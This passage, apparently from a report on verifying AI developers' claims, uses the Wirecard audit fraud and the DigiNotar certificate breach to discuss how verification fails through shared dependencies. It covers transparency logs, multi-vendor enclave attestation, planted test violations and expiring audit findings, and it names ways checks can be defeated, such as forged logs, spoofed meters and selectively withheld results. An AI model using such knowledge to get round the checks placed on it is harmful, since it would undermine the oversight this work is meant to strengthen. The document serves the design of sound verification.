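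The money was supposedly in accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reports that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee to verify funds at OCBC Bank in Singapore. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. A review for the German parliament found that for several years EY had not asked a Singapore bank for crucial account information. Wirecard said in 2019 that the balances had moved to the Philippines. Macau Daily Times reports that the two Philippine banks named as holding the money denied any dealings with the company, and one said its officers' signatures on a document were forged.

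Wirecard's auditor, EY, collected documents from Wirecard and the trustee, but both sources could be corrupt, however many documents they supplied. EY could have avoided relying on them by writing to the bank, OCBC, at an address it had found for itself. Someone verifying an AI developer's claims can likewise check a chipmaker's signature directly instead of accepting a cloud company's verdict, or ask the electricity supplier for a meter reading instead of taking the developer's copy.

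Hiring a second audit firm did not guarantee a second source of evidence either. Wirecard brought in KPMG for a special investigation. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that forged papers about a €50 million payment, supposedly from one of the trust accounts, went to both EY and KPMG. (The accountant denied any part in the wider fraud.) KPMG did complain, according to NZ Herald, that it had not received bank statements for about €1 billion of payments and could not "conclusively assess the reliability of the bank confirmations".

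Wirecard sounded more confident in its own summary of the report. *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) opened by describing the revenues from the disputed business as "verified", with the qualification "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". It also listed balance confirmations among the documents KPMG had received. KPMG had received them but could not tell whether they were reliable.

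In March 2023 Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found that the auditors had breached their professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the audit firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients. The firm could appeal the decision. The penalty may make future auditors more careful, but it came almost three years after the company collapsed.

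### DigiNotar: any one signature was enough

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site's name. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements, and each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. In 2011, almost any authority on the list could sign a certificate for any site.

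DigiNotar was a Dutch authority on those lists. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that would have let whoever held it read people's e-mail. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it knew of, without telling the public. An outside security audit then concluded that DigiNotar had revoked them all, but the Google certificate was still valid. In late August a user in Iran brought it to light by reporting a warning from Google's browser, Chrome. Google had given Chrome a separate list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's own sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that investigated the break-in, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate.

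Fox-IT also found that DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, so nobody could be sure that the list of false certificates was complete. Browser makers therefore stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates, including legitimate ones, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

Having many authorities made the system weaker, because an attacker had to compromise only one of them. If a browser accepts 100 authorities and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.5%. Requiring two authorities to sign every certificate would have made the system stronger.

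#### A public log of certificates

The main reply was Certificate Transparency, which the Google engineers Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified in 2013. It works as follows:

1. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which anyone can read.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that comes without such promises. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018.
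4. Website owners, or companies they hire, search the logs for certificates that they did not order.

The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then pairs the results the same way until one hash remains. Changing or deleting any entry changes that final hash. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about 30 hashes, one for each round of pairing, because each round halves the number of hashes. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

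A certificate authority can still sign a false certificate, but using it against an up-to-date browser leaves a public record unless the log operators also cheat. The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues includes a transparency log for attested test results, and a customer's software could similarly refuse any service whose result is not in the log.

The analogy is weak at step 4. A website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, but when a developer tests its own model on public questions, no outsider knows how many entries there should be. A log can stop the developer from quietly deleting a published result, but not from withholding a bad result in the first place.

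### Choosing checks with different weaknesses

To reduce common-cause failure, the verifier should choose checks that depend on different roots of trust. For each pair of checks, it can ask which person, company, key or program could defeat both. For example, an attestation depends on the chipmaker's key, but an optical tap on the data centre's cables does not. Two attestations from the same make of chip depend on the same key hierarchy, even if different auditors request them.

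A crude check may therefore be more useful than another precise one. The three checks with a β of 50% together miss 5% of false claims. One of those checks and a check that misses 40% but shares no weakness with it together miss 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. Interviews and whistleblower programmes may help for this reason, although they are much less precise than a power meter.

For their highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend several independently selected audit teams "with no shared dependencies". That would be difficult to arrange, because teams that are independent of one another may still receive the same records from the developer, as EY and KPMG did from Wirecard. The teams would need to obtain at least some of their evidence by separate routes.

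#### Several makes of enclave

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' enclaves, which lets readers decide which attestation to trust. This strengthens integrity (nobody has altered the result) but weakens confidentiality. The table is based on an assumed 2% chance that each vendor's technology is broken, independent of the others.

| Vendors | Forged result, if the reader requires all attestations to agree | Forged result, if any one attestation is enough | Leak of the weights or questions |
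|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Attestations from several vendors improve integrity only if the reader requires all of them. If the developer can choose which one to present, a forger can pick the weakest vendor, as DigiNotar's intruder picked a weak authority. Honest results will differ slightly between machines, so the parties need to agree in advance how close the scores must be.

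Even then, the 0.0008% is correct only if the vendors' machines fail independently. If all three machines are in the developer's building, its engineers can physically attack each of them. A faulty scoring program would also give the same wrong score on all three. A developer with very valuable weights might reasonably prefer one vendor at a neutral site to three vendors on its own premises.

### Planting violations to test the verifier

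Most of the miss rates in these calculations are guesses. A tester could measure them by making false claims on purpose and counting how many the verifier catches. The tester could slip an altered model into a service, remove a few runs from a log or start an undeclared training job, much as Kimpson recommends for power monitors. The checkers should not know which cases are false or when to expect them. An outside body would have to keep a list of the false cases and make sure that no planted record remained in the real accounts afterwards.

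By the earlier sampling formula, catching all of 59 planted violations is good evidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Equally good evidence that it is below 1% requires catching all of 299.

Planted violations can also reveal when checks fail for the same reason. Suppose a tester plants 200 violations and two checks miss 20 each. If the misses were independent, about two violations would get past both checks. If ten do, the tester can look for a common cause. With three checks, the tester should also count the violations that get past all three.

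The results apply only to violations like the planted ones. They also don't measure how likely a developer is to interfere, because a developer that cooperates with the exercise isn't trying to hide anything. For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues add a stronger test in which a hostile team attacks the verification methods themselves. The team could try forging a log or spoofing a meter, and would find weaknesses that a test using only ordinary violations would miss.

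### Findings that expire

Even a correct finding becomes less reliable as the developer changes its systems. Suppose there is a 3% chance each week of a change large enough to undermine an evaluation. The chance of no such change is 0.97^12, or 69%, after 12 weeks and 45% after 26. If nobody checked for changes, the five-link argument would fall from 0.75 to about 0.52 after 12 weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. It would lapse after a set time, or lose its status as soon as one of the conditions changed. They suggest different schedules for different matters:

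- Auditors would review slow-moving things, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
- Software would continuously monitor the behaviour and settings of the public service.

Information security and aviation already have rules for when a change requires a new review. In aviation, for example, an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers update their systems far more often, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, a series of small changes could alter the system without triggering a review.

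A fixed expiry date doesn't depend on the developer reporting a change, but it can't correct an audit that was wrong on the first day. EY approved Wirecard's accounts year after year, so each opinion was recent, but for several of those years the auditors relied on the same kind of documents.

### Publishing what the auditors took on trust

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions under which the examined part represents the whole company. For the 12% score, a list of such assumptions might include these:

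| Assumption | Who vouches for it | Findings that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has extracted the chip's signing key | The chipmaker | The score is authentic; customers get the same model |
| The developer made no other runs of this test | The developer | The score is not the worst of several |
| The refusal-free version has the same abilities as the product | The developer | The low score reflects a lack of ability |
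| Two weeks were long enough to find the best harness | The evaluator | The low score reflects a lack of ability |

The second column shows common causes of failure. If the developer vouches for most of the entries, the findings that depend on them are only as reliable as the developer, even if they come from different instruments. The third column shows which findings to reconsider when an assumption fails. For example, if researchers publish a way to extract the signing key, the score's authenticity is in doubt.

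A reader who disagrees with the auditor can also replace any entry with their own probability and recalculate the result. A customer choosing a chatbot might accept the developer's word about other runs, while a foreign government might give it a 50% chance of being true.

An auditor's list of assumptions will omit any it doesn't know it is making, and a company's lawyers might turn the list into a general disclaimer. The entries need to be specific enough for someone to test. "We relied on information from management" is of little use, but "The developer gave us chip records for two data centres, and we did not check whether it has a third" gives the next verifier something to investigate.
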